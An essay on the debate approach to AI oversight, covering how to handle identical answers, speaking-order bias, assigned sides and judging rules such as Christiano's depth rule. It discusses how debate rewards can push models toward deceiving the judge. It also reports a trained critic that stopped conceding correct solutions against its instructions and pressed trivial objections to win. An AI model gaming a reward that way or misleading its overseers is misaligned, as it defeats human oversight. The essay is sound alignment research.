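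The designer could instead reward both debaters when both are honest. Irving and colleagues considered and rejected this because the designer has no independent test of honesty. Two debaters could earn the reward by telling lies that are consistent with each other.

There is little evidence on how draws affect training. Kenton and colleagues (2026) report that preliminary debate runs that allowed draws did no better than training without an opponent. They give no details of the draw rule, so the result could reflect the training signal lost in draws or something else about those runs.

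### Ties that go to the first speaker

Before this discussion, Demski had thought that in debate one debater answers first, the other sees that answer before giving its own, and a tie counts as a win for the first. These rules keep the debaters from agreeing, because the second debater is certain to lose if it repeats the first answer.

Suppose the first debater gives the true answer *t*, which beats the false answer *x* 70% of the time and the false answer *z* 90% of the time. The second debater's best choice is *x*, the lie that is easiest to defend, which wins 30% of debates. The first debater may still do best by telling the truth, so a user who takes the first answer gets the right one. But this is no longer a truth-telling equilibrium, because only one debater chooses the true answer.

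This rule leaves the second debater no real choice when the only permitted answers are yes and no, but with free text the second debater may be able to give a different answer without lying. If the first says Bali, the second could say "Bali, in May" and win by being more useful. Demski's claim that the second debater has to lie assumes that every different answer is false, which is often wrong for free-response questions.

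His main concern was the honest judge's initial trust in the first speaker. Suppose the first speaker has been right in 95% of debates, or odds of 19 to 1. It then lies, and the second speaker presents evidence that is ten times as likely if the first answer is false as if it is true. The judge's odds are still 19 to 10 in favour of the lie, or about 66%, so the judge rules for the liar.

If no evidence in the debate can shift the judge's odds by more than a factor of 10, the first speaker can lie safely whenever the judge's initial trust is above 10 in 11, or about 91%. A judge who bases that trust on how often first speakers are right therefore can't keep them honest more than about 91% of the time, because above that rate they benefit from lying.

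Demski illustrated the problem with a debate about the sum of a long list of numbers. The first debater says 92. The second says 91 and adds that the first half of the list comes to 50 and the second half to 41. The first debater could check and dispute these subtotals, but instead it offers no support for its own answer and points out that first speakers are usually right. The judge doesn't have time to add up the list and has little else to go on. The second debater's reasons have only given its opponent more claims to dispute.

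Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 paper, answered that a debater who justifies its claims should beat one who neither justifies its own claims nor challenges its opponent's. That would restore the incentive to argue. But a judge who follows this rule early in training may have to rule against the answer that seems more likely, and so isn't an honest judge. Christiano expected the rule to match the judge's honest opinion if debate works and the judge believes it does.

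Kosoy pointed out that the judge could also become lax in a symmetric game. As answers improve, the judge may get used to giving high scores and stop examining the arguments. A judge who trusts both debaters equally doesn't favour either, though, and conflicting answers are still a reason to look closely. Laxity does more harm when both debaters make the same mistake, because then nothing prompts the judge to check.

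Irving and colleagues suggest several remedies for an advantage from speaking order. The debaters could make their statements simultaneously, or play each debate twice with the order swapped. The judge could also give one side extra points, as in Go, where the second player gets 6.5. These remedies balance the rewards but don't remove the judge's reason for trusting whoever answered first. If the judge always sides with the first speaker, for example, each debater wins once when the order is swapped, and the designer learns nothing about their answers.

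### Hiding who answered first

Demski suggested keeping the order but hiding it from the judge. The second debater still has to give a different answer, so there is always something to argue about. The judge sees the two answers in random order, so they can't favour the first speaker.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) take a similar precaution in *Learning from Self-Debate*, where they train a model to compare two of its own solutions to a maths problem. One version of their method pairs a solution that gives the model's most common answer with one that gives its second most common. The most common answer is more likely to be right, so if it always came first, the model could learn to choose the first solution every time. They therefore randomise the order.

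Random order hides which answer came first, but an answer's content may still reveal it. Demski imagined a debater telling the judge that its opponent's answer is what someone would choose after seeing the first answer and looking for something close to it. If that argument is convincing, the judge should treat it as strong evidence.

The debaters may even be able to prove who went first. Irving and colleagues propose letting each debater see the other's activations, the numbers a network computes internally, because this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover. But the activations could also show that one debater had seen the other's answer before choosing its own. The designer would have to either limit this access or stop hiding the order. Kosoy proposed a version with four AIs, in which two give answers and the other two argue. A secret coin flip makes one answerer the proponent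 and the other the opponent, and the two that argue don't know which is which.

Even if the order stays hidden, the second debater must give a different answer from the first. This fix restores the judge's impartiality and the training signal, but it does not restore an equilibrium in which both debaters choose the true answer.

### Drawing until the answers differ

Rohin Shah, now a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought ordinary machine-learning techniques could handle cases where both debaters give the same answer. The designer can discard the matching pair and either draw new answers or move on to another question. If nearly every pair matches, he added, training is probably finished.

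Moving on to a new question saves computation, but the debaters learn nothing about the questions on which they agree, which could include some they both get wrong. Drawing new answers to the same question avoids this, but takes more samples as the debaters converge. If the network gives its most common answer 99% of the time, the designer must draw about 50 pairs of answers on average to find two that differ, and at 99.9% about 500. Adding noise to the network may not help for long, since Demski expected training to remove the influence of noise that gives the debaters no useful information.

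Whether agreement means that training is finished depends on why the debaters agree. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate (2025)* offers some support for Shah. Models trained on the majority answer from their own debates did about as well as models trained on the correct answers. But a majority mostly strengthens what the models already tend to believe. If five independent debaters are each right 60% of the time on a yes/no question, their majority is right 68% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. Copies of one network also tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent debaters.

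Liu and colleagues deal with a similar loss of signal. Their method draws eight solutions to each problem and gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The strength of the update for a solution is

(its reward − the average reward of the eight) / (the standard deviation of the eight rewards).

When all eight rewards are equal, the numerator is zero for every solution, so the problem provides no training signal. Liu and colleagues therefore drop problems that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. For each remaining problem, they pair either two random solutions, which may have the same answer, or the two most common answers.

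They then tested five copies of each model discussing problems from four maths benchmarks. For the largest model, average accuracy after one round was 61.6% with common-answer pairs, 60.0% with random pairs and 53.6% without the debate training. For the smallest, both kinds of pair gave 35.8%. Guaranteed disagreement may help a little, but choosing the most common answers also changes which mistakes the model sees.

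This result doesn't carry over directly to debate before a judge, because Liu and colleagues know the correct answers and the copies are not competing. A debate designer would need to know the answers already to filter questions this way. The designer could still pair the two most common answers, but only if the solutions contain at least two different answers. If the network gives its most common answer 98% of the time, all eight solutions will agree on about 85% of questions.

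Shah also suggested importance sampling, in which the designer draws answers from a distribution that produces more disagreement and weights each debate to correct for the change. If the network gives an answer with probability 0.001 and the designer draws it with probability 0.1, each debate about it gets one hundredth of its normal weight. The average update is the same as in ordinary training, but it comes from a hundred times as many debates about that answer, so it is much less noisy. Learning becomes more reliable but no faster on average, and the method only helps if the new distribution includes the right answer.

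Shah also suggested an entropy bonus, an extra reward for varying one's answers, which the designer gradually reduces to zero. If the bonus has weight β, a debater does best by choosing each answer with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power (reward/β). Suppose the true answer earns 0.6 more than any false one and β is 0.2. The debater then chooses the truth about 20 times as often as each false answer. It tells the truth 95% of the time if there is one false answer, but only 2% of the time if there are a thousand, and β would then have to fall to about 0.06 to bring this back to 95%.

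The bonus therefore needs much more careful tuning for free text than for yes/no questions, even when the debaters choose their answers in both formats. Debaters have a reason to lie occasionally while the bonus is in place, and they may start to agree again once it is removed. A debater could also earn the bonus by varying its wording, answering "Bali" one time and "the island of Bali" the next. Demski thought that some version of Shah's suggestions would probably work.

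### Deciding whether two answers are the same

All of these ways of drawing different answers require a person or program to recognise when two answers are the same. This is trivial for yes/no questions, but comparing strings isn't enough for free text. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say (2026)* gives the example of "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and "the FBI", and notes that text-matching rules both miss some matches and produce false ones. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests (2025)*, "The early Polish state" and "Poland" mean the same thing in context but score zero for word overlap.

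Language models do much better. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation (2025)* finds that current models are very good at matching a free-form answer to a reference answer known to be correct. *CorpusQA (2026)* instructs the model to decide whether two answers are equivalent without trying to solve the problem. The same instruction would suit debate, because a model that solved the problem first would act as a second judge.

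Sometimes nobody can tell whether two answers are the same without solving the problem. Most people can see that 2⁷ and 128 are the same number, but deciding whether two explanations of a disease describe the same mechanism may be as hard as finding the cause. A debate also has no reference answer to check the debaters' answers against, and the designer doesn't yet trust either one.

Even a small error rate in matching answers becomes serious as the debaters agree more often. Suppose a matching program wrongly labels 1% of identical pairs as different and never makes the opposite mistake. If 98% of pairs are identical, then out of 10,000 pairs it sends 200 real disagreements and 98 false ones to debate, so about a third of the debates are between identical answers. If 99.8% of pairs are identical, the share rises to 83%. In these debates the judge has to choose a winner on something other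 than which answer is correct, such as style. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* gives some reason to expect this kind of error. Its small matching model differed from a much larger one in accuracy by only 1.4% on average, but in most cases the small one was stricter and rejected less obvious rewordings.

If ties went to the first speaker, the second debater would have a reason to reword the true answer until the program mistakenly classified it as different. It could then avoid the automatic loss without having to defend a lie.

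The designer also needs to know whether two different answers exclude each other. "Bali" and "somewhere warm" can both be good advice, so a judge who accepts one has learned little about the other. *SAGE-QA (2026)*, a method for evaluating answers to questions about a text, grades the match between two answers from 1, for full equivalence, down to 0, for "Unrelated or contradictory meaning." Grouping the two is sensible when marking an answer against a correct one, since both kinds of mismatch fail. But a debate designer can't tell from a score of 0 whether two answers exclude each other, because unrelated answers can both be true.

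Demski added that two answers may be hard to compare. If the question is about large-scale irrigation, one debater might discuss the flow of water and the other how to share the benefits of public infrastructure. The judge might not be able to tell whether these answers conflict, but would still have to decide which is better.

### Giving the debaters different questions

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the foundations of AI agents, suggested dropping the requirement that both debaters answer the same question. Demski described a version that he said might be simpler than Garrabrant's original idea. In it, the designer draws two unrelated claims, A and B. One player defends A and another criticises that defence, and two more players do the same for B. The defender of A and the critic of B form a team against the other two, and the judge decides which team did better.

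The two claims are almost never the same, so the debaters almost always have something to dispute, and nobody has to decide whether the claims are equivalent or mutually exclusive. Demski thought this solved his problem completely. He reported Garrabrant's view that ordinary debate only looks simpler because it hides how hard it is to compare two answers to the same question.

The trained model has learned to defend and criticise claims rather than to answer questions. Garrabrant proposed getting an answer by asking it to defend a claim about its own defence, for example that it will convince the user that the best forecast for tomorrow's weather is the first one it mentions. The model then chooses the forecast. In training, the designer draws the claims and the players have no choice about an ordinary one, so a truth-telling equilibrium is possible only for claims that leave the answer open,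 as the forecast claim does.

Shah agreed that comparing answers is difficult but thought that a shared question makes it meaningfully easier. Without a shared question, the way claims are assigned can also favour one team. If A is true and B is false, the team that defends A and criticises B has the better side of both arguments. Debating each pair of claims again with the teams swapped would balance this, but it would take twice as many debates. Kosoy found the proposal interesting but didn't think it solved the problem of a biased judge.

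### Letting only one debater answer

Recent work often avoids identical answers by having only one debater answer. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), a Proposer predicts the answer and a Responder only tries to show that the prediction is false. If both know how the judge will decide, the Proposer's best strategy is always to give the true answer, with arguments that the Responder can't refute.

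Kenton and colleagues use a similar arrangement in the main experiments of their 2026 paper. Alice solves a maths problem, Bob criticises the solution, and the judge votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes go to Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25, so their interests always conflict, even when Alice is right.

The default instructions told Bob to put the truth before winning and to confirm any correct solution. Early in training he often conceded, but his reward was highest when the judge rejected Alice's answer, and late in training he rarely conceded. He either pointed to steps Alice had skipped or complained about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. A second version of the instructions, which told him always to make the strongest case against Alice, led to the same behaviour.

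## When the answers are assigned

A designer can also rule out identical answers by assigning the debaters different ones. For a yes/no question, a coin flip decides who defends yes and who defends no. Demski came to like this arrangement after Kosoy described it. Heckett and Conitzer observe that people often appoint two parties to argue opposite sides, even when neither had a prior connection to the matter, because the party on the correct side will generally have more and better arguments.

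### What the designer gains

The debaters now always disagree, so every debate has a winner and a loser and gives the training algorithm something to learn from. A network that would answer Bali 99% of the time still has to argue for Alaska in half of its debates. The designer also compares the two answers only once, when writing the question, and doesn't need a program to decide whether two free-text answers mean the same thing.

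Assigning sides at random also removes the judge's reason to trust the first speaker. If a fair coin decides the sides, first speakers defend the true answer in half of all debates, so a first speaker can't win by pointing to their past record. But the judge can still favor one answer. If the correct answer to 70% of the designer's questions is yes, a judge who notices this will lean towards yes whoever defends it. To prevent this, the designer would also have to choose questions so that yes is correct half the time.

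The order in which the judge reads the answers should be randomised separately. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that model judges often favoured answers in one position, either first or second, and did so more after a debate than in other set-ups. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* recommends judging every transcript twice with the answers swapped. Kenton and colleagues found that this required twice as many judgements without significantly improving average accuracy, and concluded that a random order is enough. They also report that the earlier experiments always put the correct answer first when they used a single order, which would have made a judge that tended to pick the first answer look accurate.

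Assigning the answers also keeps debaters in practice at rebutting lies, an advantage Demski and Kosoy didn't discuss. In the bad training cycle described earlier, honest debaters forget how to rebut lies because they no longer meet any, but debaters with assigned answers meet one in every debate. Irving and colleagues worry about a system that is safe only because its debaters happen to have stayed honest, since it probably couldn't cope if one suddenly started lying. Assigned debates give debaters practice for that situation.

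### What the designer loses

In Kovařík and Carey's game, the debaters first choose their answers and then argue. Assigning the answers removes only the first step. If the designer gives one debater the true answer *t* and the other a false answer *b*, their argument is still a zero-sum game with a value *v*(*t*, *b*). Both debaters have optimal ways to argue, and these form a Nash equilibrium.

It isn't a truth-telling equilibrium, though, because that requires both debaters to choose the true answer, and here neither chooses an answer. Weaker versions of a truth-telling equilibrium fail for the same reason. When ties went to the first speaker, at least the first debater could choose the truth, and in the games with a cycle of answers, both debaters chose it some of the time. With assigned answers, exactly one debater defends the truth, whatever the incentives are.

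In equilibrium, both debaters can make only true statements even though one of them is trying to make the judge believe something false. In the ten-step proof, the debater who defends "not valid" does best by making true statements about something else while the opponent runs out of time.

A debater with the false answer could concede that the other side is right. Suppose the true side wins 70% of debates, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1. The debater with the false answer then averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 if it fights and −1 if it concedes. Honesty therefore lowers its average score by 0.6, a gap that disappears only if the false side never wins.

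Many training algorithms would here strengthen winning arguments for falsehoods as much as winning arguments for truths, even though the true side wins more often. They compare each reward with the average for the same situation, which is 0.4 for the true side and −0.4 for the false side. A win for the true side is therefore 0.6 above its average and happens 70% of the time, while a win for the false side is 1.4 above its average and happens 30% of the time. Multiplying each margin by its frequency gives 0.42 for both sides. Kenton and colleagues (2026) report that Radhakrishnan (2023) and Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained debaters with assigned answers, using reading questions with two options and giving debaters the incorrect option half the time.

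Irving and colleagues reply to a similar worry about their own proposal that ordinary reinforcement learning can also teach a system to fool its reward function. This is a fair point, but the two debate formats reward deception under different conditions. A debater that chooses its own answer gains from picking a false one only if it can beat the opponent's answer, while a debater assigned a false answer gains from misleading the judge whenever doing so gives that answer any chance of winning.

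The designer must instead rely on the verdict, which is right only as often as the true side wins. This standard is much harder to meet. Suppose the truth beats every false answer 60% of the time. Debaters who choose their answers and play optimally will then always give the true answer, because even a small advantage makes it the best choice. If the answers are assigned, four verdicts in ten will be wrong.

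Repeating the debate can help. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the majority verdict of about 65 debates is right 95% of the time. But if the same misleading argument works on the judge each time, the majority will be wrong too.

### Using assigned debates to predict free choice

The table *M* describes both formats, although they reward different things. A designer can find the entry *M*(*a*, *b*) by assigning *a* and *b* to two optimal debaters and picking the speaking order at random. If *a* wins a share *w* of the debates, the entry is 2*w* − 1, so a win rate of 80% gives the 0.6 in the table for Bali and Alaska. To check whether truth-telling would be an equilibrium, the designer needs only the entries that pair the true answer with each false answer.

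Irving and colleagues relied on this connection when they used a digit test with fixed roles to argue that optimal play would be honest. The argument is sound as a prediction about debaters who can choose their answers. It doesn't apply to debaters trained with fixed roles, because they can't switch to the truth even though it is easier to defend.

The argument also needs the experimenter to try every lie, which was possible in the digit test because there were only nine. For each image, Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each wrong digit and counted the image as a loss for honesty if any lie won. The successful lies were mostly eights and nines. Passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 was particularly easy, probably because the players could reveal only pixels with some ink. If they could have revealed blank pixels, an honest player could have refuted the 8 by showing a blank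 pixel where an 8 would have ink.

If the experimenters had instead drawn one wrong digit at random for each image, the honest player's win rate with six pixels would have been between 88.9%, the reported rate, and 98.8%, depending on how many of the nine wrong digits could beat the honest player on the images it lost. A designer who saw only the higher figure would overestimate how often the honest player wins when the liar can choose its lie.

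An experimenter can't test every false answer to a free-response question. If one false answer in a thousand beats the truth, an experimenter who tests 100 false answers at random has about a 90% chance of finding none that do. A debater in training makes many more attempts, and each time a false answer wins, the debater becomes more likely to give it again.

Both sides also have to argue as well as they can. In the digit test, the two players used the same search, which tried out 10,000 continuations before each move. The search makes errors, and these help a liar who can take the best of nine games. Irving and colleagues reduced this effect by averaging three runs for each lie. Without the averaging, the honest player won on 87.7% of images instead of 88.9%.

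Language models are harder to trust in the role of the liar. The debaters in the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues had already had training that rewarded honesty, which may have made them worse at defending a false answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* finds that models argue more persuasively for positions they hold. Part of the true side's advantage in such a test could therefore come from the model's reluctance to lie or lack of practice at it, and training the model to win would remove that part. Kenton and colleagues note that the theory predicts accurate supervision only once the debaters have converged in training, and that theirs had no debate training. A test can also understate the true side's advantage if the honest debater argues badly.

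The true side's average win rate over many questions can also hide how often free choice leads to the truth. Suppose the true side wins 60% of all debates. If it wins 60% of the time on each question, free choice leads to the truth on all of them. If it always wins on 60% of the questions and always loses on the rest, free choice leads to a falsehood on 40% of them. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter has to run many debates on each question.

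The last requirement is that the judge decide an assigned debate the same way as one in which the debaters chose those answers themselves. In an assigned debate on a yes/no question, the judge knows that exactly one side is right, so refuting one answer proves the other. When debaters write their own answers, both can be wrong, and refuting Alaska does little to show that Bali is good. The judge may therefore decide differently even if the answers and arguments are the same, and the assigned debate would then measure the wrong entry.

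### More than two options

When a question has four options, the designer has to decide which two to debate. Kenton and colleagues paired the correct option with a random wrong one, which requires knowing the correct one. A designer who doesn't know it and draws two of the four at random will leave it out of half of the debates. With ten options, it will be missing from 80% of them. The judge in those debates still picks a winner, but both answers are wrong.

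An invented example shows how much the outcome depends on which wrong answers are offered. The debaters see a handwritten 4, and the options are 4, 9, 7 and 0. Each cell gives the percentage of debates that the row's answer wins against the column's answer.

| | 4 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **4 (true)** | – | 45 | 80 | 95 |
| **9** | 55 | – | 30 | 90 |
| **7** | 20 | 70 | – | 60 |
| **0** | 5 | 10 | 40 | – |

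An experimenter who pairs the 4 with a random wrong option measures an accuracy of (45 + 80 + 95)/3, or about 73%. Always using the 0 gives 95%, and always using the 9 gives 45%. Adding a fifth option that the 4 beats 99% of the time raises the random-option figure to 80%, although neither the debaters nor the judge has improved. Debaters who pick their own answers from the four options would give the true one only about 36% of the time, because at equilibrium they choose the 9 more often than any other option.

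Real question sets differ in how their wrong options were produced. In the sets Kenton and colleagues used, the wrong answers to one set of maths problems were a model's failed solutions, while those in a logic set were altered versions of the correct answers. A difference in accuracy between two such sets may therefore be due to how hard the wrong options are to refute rather than to the subject.

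When the designer doesn't know the right answer, a knockout compares all the options in the fewest matches, *n* − 1 for *n* options, but its result depends on which options meet. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses a knockout to choose among several solutions that a model has written to the same question. In each match, a set of model judges compares two solutions, each judge assessing one aspect such as logical soundness, and the solution with more votes advances. There are no debaters, but the designer could replace each vote with a debate.

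In the example, this dependence is large. If the 4 meets the 0 first while the 9 meets the 7, the 4 wins the knockout 66% of the time, because the 7 will probably eliminate the 9, the 4's most dangerous rival. The 4 wins 39% of the time if it meets the 9 first, and 48% of the time with a random draw.

In a round robin every option meets every other, which takes six debates for four options and 45 for ten. The paper on aspect-wise tournaments mentions Copeland's rule, which picks the option that wins the most pairings. In the example, a single round robin with random tie-breaks picks the 4 about 50% of the time, hardly better than the random knockout, which takes half as many debates. Running each pairing many times doesn't help Copeland's rule, because the 4, the 9 and the 7 each beat two of the others in the long run and so tie. Counting individual debates won would help, since the 4 wins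 more of those than any rival. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* ranked debaters with a Swiss tournament, in which neighbours in the current ranking meet in each round. The number of matches then grows roughly as *n* log *n*, faster than in a knockout but slower than in a round robin, and the same scheme could rank answers.

The designer could also appoint one debater per option and let all four argue at once. This requires only one debate, but it gives up the two-player zero-sum game that most of the theory depends on. Irving and colleagues note that games with more players are harder to solve, and that the most impressive training results have come from two-player zero-sum games. The debate may also be unfair. If the true answer looks strongest, the other three debaters have a reason to attack it, and its defender may not have time to answer them all.

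Another way is to turn each option into a yes/no question. Kovařík and Carey point out that a debate about an *n*-dimensional question can be split into *n* one-dimensional debates. Here, the designer would hold one debate on whether the digit is a 4, another on whether it is a 9, and so on. Each debate then has one true side, however many options there are, and the designer doesn't need to know which side that is. But the verdicts may conflict. If each is right 80% of the time and mistakes are independent, all four are right only 41% of the time, and the judge may well accept two digits or none.

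### Questions that deserve "it depends"

Demski passed on Misha Yagudin's objection that yes/no questions are never really so simple. For many complex questions, the best answer is something like "it depends" or "both are wrong". If the debaters have to defend yes and no anyway, they may spend the debate arguing over what the question means. The objection is also a direct argument for free-response questions, because the most useful answer is often one that corrects the question.

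Whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment may depend on the size of the rise and on local wages. If one debater is assigned yes and the other no, each will cite places where the evidence supports the assigned answer. The judge learns something from this, but neither debater is rewarded for explaining why the results differ from place to place.

The designer could make the question more precise, for example by asking about a 10% rise in a particular region over two years. This works when the designer knows which details matter, but that is often what the user wanted to find out.

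The judge could also be allowed to declare a tie. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) tests language models on questions without a consensus. Two copies of the same model take opposing stances and argue for three rounds, and a third copy decides whether one stance is better or the debate is a tie. Declaring a tie lets the judge avoid endorsing a wrong answer. This option helps less when the verdict is used as a training reward, because each debater still earns more by winning than by helping the judge see that both sides are partly right.

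Adding "it depends" as a third option gives one debater a reason to argue for it. Such a vague answer is hard to refute, so it might win even when the correct answer is yes. Irving and colleagues face the same difficulty with debaters who admit ignorance, and they point out that a designer can only partly check whether debaters do so as often as they should. The designer would easily notice debaters who always pleaded ignorance, but could miss a case where a debater should have done so and its opponent failed to get this across. The designer could require a debater who argues "it depends" to name what the answer depends on, which would give the opponent something definite to attack.

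Some questions without a clear yes or no answer can be answered with a number. Kovařík and Carey generalise yes/no questions to "How likely is Y to be true?" and "To what degree is Y true?", where one debater can argue for a higher number and the other for a lower one. This works for a claim that is 70% likely, but not for a question that rests on a false assumption, such as which of two suspects committed a crime when both are innocent.

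The objection is most serious for questions with no right answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* deliberately uses subjective questions, where neither the judge nor the debaters have a ground truth, so it can't compute the judge's accuracy. Trust in assigned debate depends on how often the true side wins, so a designer can't tell whether to trust it on these questions.

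### Where the answer comes from in use

If training has worked, a system trained on chosen answers has learned to give good ones, so the user can ask a question and take its first statement as the answer. Irving and colleagues add that the system could simulate a debate with itself before answering, but it doesn't have to.

A system trained on assigned answers learns to make the best case for whatever it is told to defend. Its training never rewarded it for choosing Bali over Alaska, so there is no more reason than before to trust its own preference. To get an answer, the user has to supply the options, run the debate and wait for a verdict. A knockout among ten options takes nine debates. A model trained to imitate the judge can reduce this work, but its mistakes add to the judge's.

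A judge's mistakes also have different effects in the two systems. In training on chosen answers, a wrong verdict is one noisy reward among thousands, and debaters can still learn to give true answers as long as those win more often than not. But a user who relies on the verdict of an assigned debate gets a wrong answer whenever the judge is wrong. The judge also has to reach its verdict while listening to debaters trained to persuade it, one of which is defending something false.

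A deployed judge doesn't have to accept a winner in every debate. Kovařík and Carey's model allows the judge to ignore a suspicious or uninformative debate. This protects the user from some wrong verdicts but leaves them without an answer, probably on the questions where they most needed help.

The designer can avoid running debates once the system is in use by training another model, with the judge's verdicts on the options as rewards. But the new model chooses what to say, and it learns to give answers that the judge tends to accept, whether or not they are true.

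### A free answer followed by an assigned argument

This suggests a mixed design. One model, the writer, answers the question in free text. Two others, an advocate and a critic, then argue about whether the answer is correct. That is a yes/no question with assigned sides, so the debaters always disagree and nobody has to compare two free-text answers. The writer can still say "it depends on the size of the rise", which makes Yagudin's objection much weaker. The writer earns a reward if the judge accepts the answer.

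The 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues come close to this. In them, Alice is both writer and advocate. In the longer version of the game, she solves the problem, Bob criticises her solution, and she writes a rebuttal that earns the same reward as the solution.

Like any debaters with assigned answers, the advocate and the critic cannot choose the truth. The writer can, so there is again an answering phase, but with only one player. Let *q*(*a*) be the probability that the judge accepts answer *a* after the advocate and the critic have both argued as well as they can. The writer does best by giving the answer with the highest *q*. It therefore has a reason to tell the truth only if *q*(*t*), the probability for the true answer *t*, is at least as high as *q*(*b*) for every false answer *b*, and a reason to prefer the truth only if *q*(*t*) is higher than every *q*(*b*).

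This condition is similar, but not identical, to the one on *M* for two debaters who choose their answers. Suppose the true answer to a medical question needs a long explanation, and the judge accepts it 60% of the time but accepts a simpler false answer 65% of the time. The writer will give the false answer, even if the true one would win 70% of debates between the two, because the judge never sees them side by side. However, the writer never faces a cycle like the one between the 4, the 9 and the 7, because each answer has a single acceptance rate and so one is always best or tied for best.

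The missing comparison also makes vague answers attractive. If the traveller asks where to go and the writer says "somewhere warm", the critic has almost nothing to attack. In the 2018 game, Bob could beat that answer by saying Bali. Irving and colleagues said they used two answers because someone who sees only "Alaska" can't easily tell whether a better answer exists. The designer could let the critic object by naming a better answer, as a second writer would, and tell the judge to reject answers that are true but less useful than they could be.

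Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting wrong answers does more harm in training than rejecting right ones, because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is fine, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. For a writer deciding between *t* and *b*, though, both mistakes reduce the incentive to tell the truth by the same amount. If the judge accepts the truth 80% of the time and the lie 20% of the time, the writer gains 0.6 by telling the truth instead of lying. That gain falls to 0.4 if the judge accepts the lie 20 percentage points more often or the truth 20 points less often.

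A critic that is too strong does as much damage as one that is too weak. When the judge rejects nearly every answer, true and false answers earn almost the same reward, so the writer has little reason to prefer the truth. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues saw the criticisms from Bob, the critic, grow much longer until he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that such limits also keep the critic from fully explaining a real flaw.

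Even a balanced game gets harder to judge as the writer improves. Once most of the writer's answers are true, the critic is usually arguing against a true answer, and a judge who knows this has reason to trust the writer, just as Demski's judge had reason to trust the first speaker. Kenton and colleagues kept their judge fixed throughout training, so it could not learn this trust from the writer's record or learn to recognise a misleading argument that had worked on it before.

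## Whether a false answer is exposed in the time available

If the designer assigns the answers, the user gets the right verdict only when the debater on the true side can expose the other side's mistake before the debate ends. If the debaters choose their answers, the outcome of the same contest determines the entries in the table *M*, and therefore which answers they choose.

Demski tested ways of judging this contest on the number-adding task described earlier. The debaters can add the whole list, but the judge can add only two numbers at a time. Take a list of eight:

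14, 9, 20, 7, 6, 15, 12, 8

The total is 91. Bob says 91 and Alice says 92. Bob can expose her error by making her split the list.

1. Alice says that the first four numbers come to 50 and the last four to 42. The judge can confirm that 50 and 42 make 92.
2. Bob disputes the 42.
3. Alice splits the last four numbers into pairs. She says that 6 and 15 make 21, and that 12 and 8 make 21.
4. Bob disputes the last pair. The judge adds 12 and 8 and gets 20.

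Alice could have put the error elsewhere, but her subtotals have to add up to 92, so at least one of them is wrong at every step. Each objection halves the part of the list in dispute. Nine objections narrow the dispute from 1,024 numbers to a single pair, and nineteen do the same for a list of about a million. If Alice had said 91 and given correct subtotals, Bob would have had nothing to dispute.

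The judge has checked one pair out of four and has only the debaters' claims about the other three. Whether Bob wins depends on the rule the judge follows.

### Three judging rules that fail on the sum

Under the simplest rule, the judge reports an honest belief about which total is more likely. Early in training, the debaters state subtotals roughly at random. A debater defending 91 might have got the last pair wrong just as often, so Alice's mistake is hardly evidence about the total. The verdict stays close to 50/50, Bob gets no reward for finding the error, and neither debater has a reason to learn to split the list. Late in training, the judge's trust in the first speaker causes the problem described earlier. Assigning sides by coin flip fixes that problem but not the early one.

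School debating competitions suggest another rule, under which a claim counts as true unless the opponent refutes it, and a refutation counts unless someone refutes it in turn. Demski quickly rejected this rule because it rewards whoever speaks last. Suppose Bob has just shown that 12 and 8 make 20. Alice uses the final turn to say she put the missing 1 in the wrong place and the first half really comes to 51. The judge can't check this in one step and Bob has no turn left, so the 51 stands and Alice wins.

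Demski had more hope for a rule under which the first debater to say something false loses. The judge has to recognise the falsehood, perhaps with the opponent's help, and if neither debater is caught, the judge decides by their honest belief. But under this rule unrefuted subtotals don't count as true, so they don't support the total, and each one gives the opponent something to attack. A debater who has a 2% chance of a slip in each subtotal and states ten of them will be caught in about 18% of debates. A debater who says only "92" avoids this risk, because nobody can show the judge in one step that 92 is wrong. Both debaters therefore do best to state no subtotals, and the judge has to guess.

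### Christiano's depth rule

Christiano answered with a rule for what the judge may conclude when nobody objects. A debate of depth *N* has room for *N* successive challenges.

- At depth 0, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters have said.
- At depth *N* + 1, if neither debater challenges anything, the judge assumes that each of them could have defended every statement in a debate of depth *N*, and answers on that basis.
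- If a debater does challenge a statement, the two hold a depth-*N* debate about that statement alone, and its winner wins everything.

Demski objected that Christiano's first version didn't cover challenges. Christiano then pointed him to the rules OpenAI had been using, which is where the last item comes from.

For the sum, the rule works upwards from the pairs. At depth 0, the judge can check that 12 and 8 make 20. At depth 1, Bob says that the last four numbers make 41 because the pairs make 21 and 20. Alice could have challenged either pair and won if it were wrong, so if she challenges neither, the judge accepts 41. By the same reasoning, the judge accepts 91 at depth 2. A debate of depth *N* can cover 2^(*N*+1) numbers, so depth 9 is enough for a list of 1,024. The rule also helps early in training, because Alice loses for one wrong pair even if the judge doesn't yet know the total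 of the whole list.

Christiano conceded that the judge's assumption is false at the start of training. Even at the end of training, the lack of a challenge shows only that neither debater expected to gain much from making one. A judge may also see two conflicting answers that both survive at depth *N*. Christiano said that what the judge can infer from this is an open research question, and hoped the inferences would grow stronger as *N* increases.

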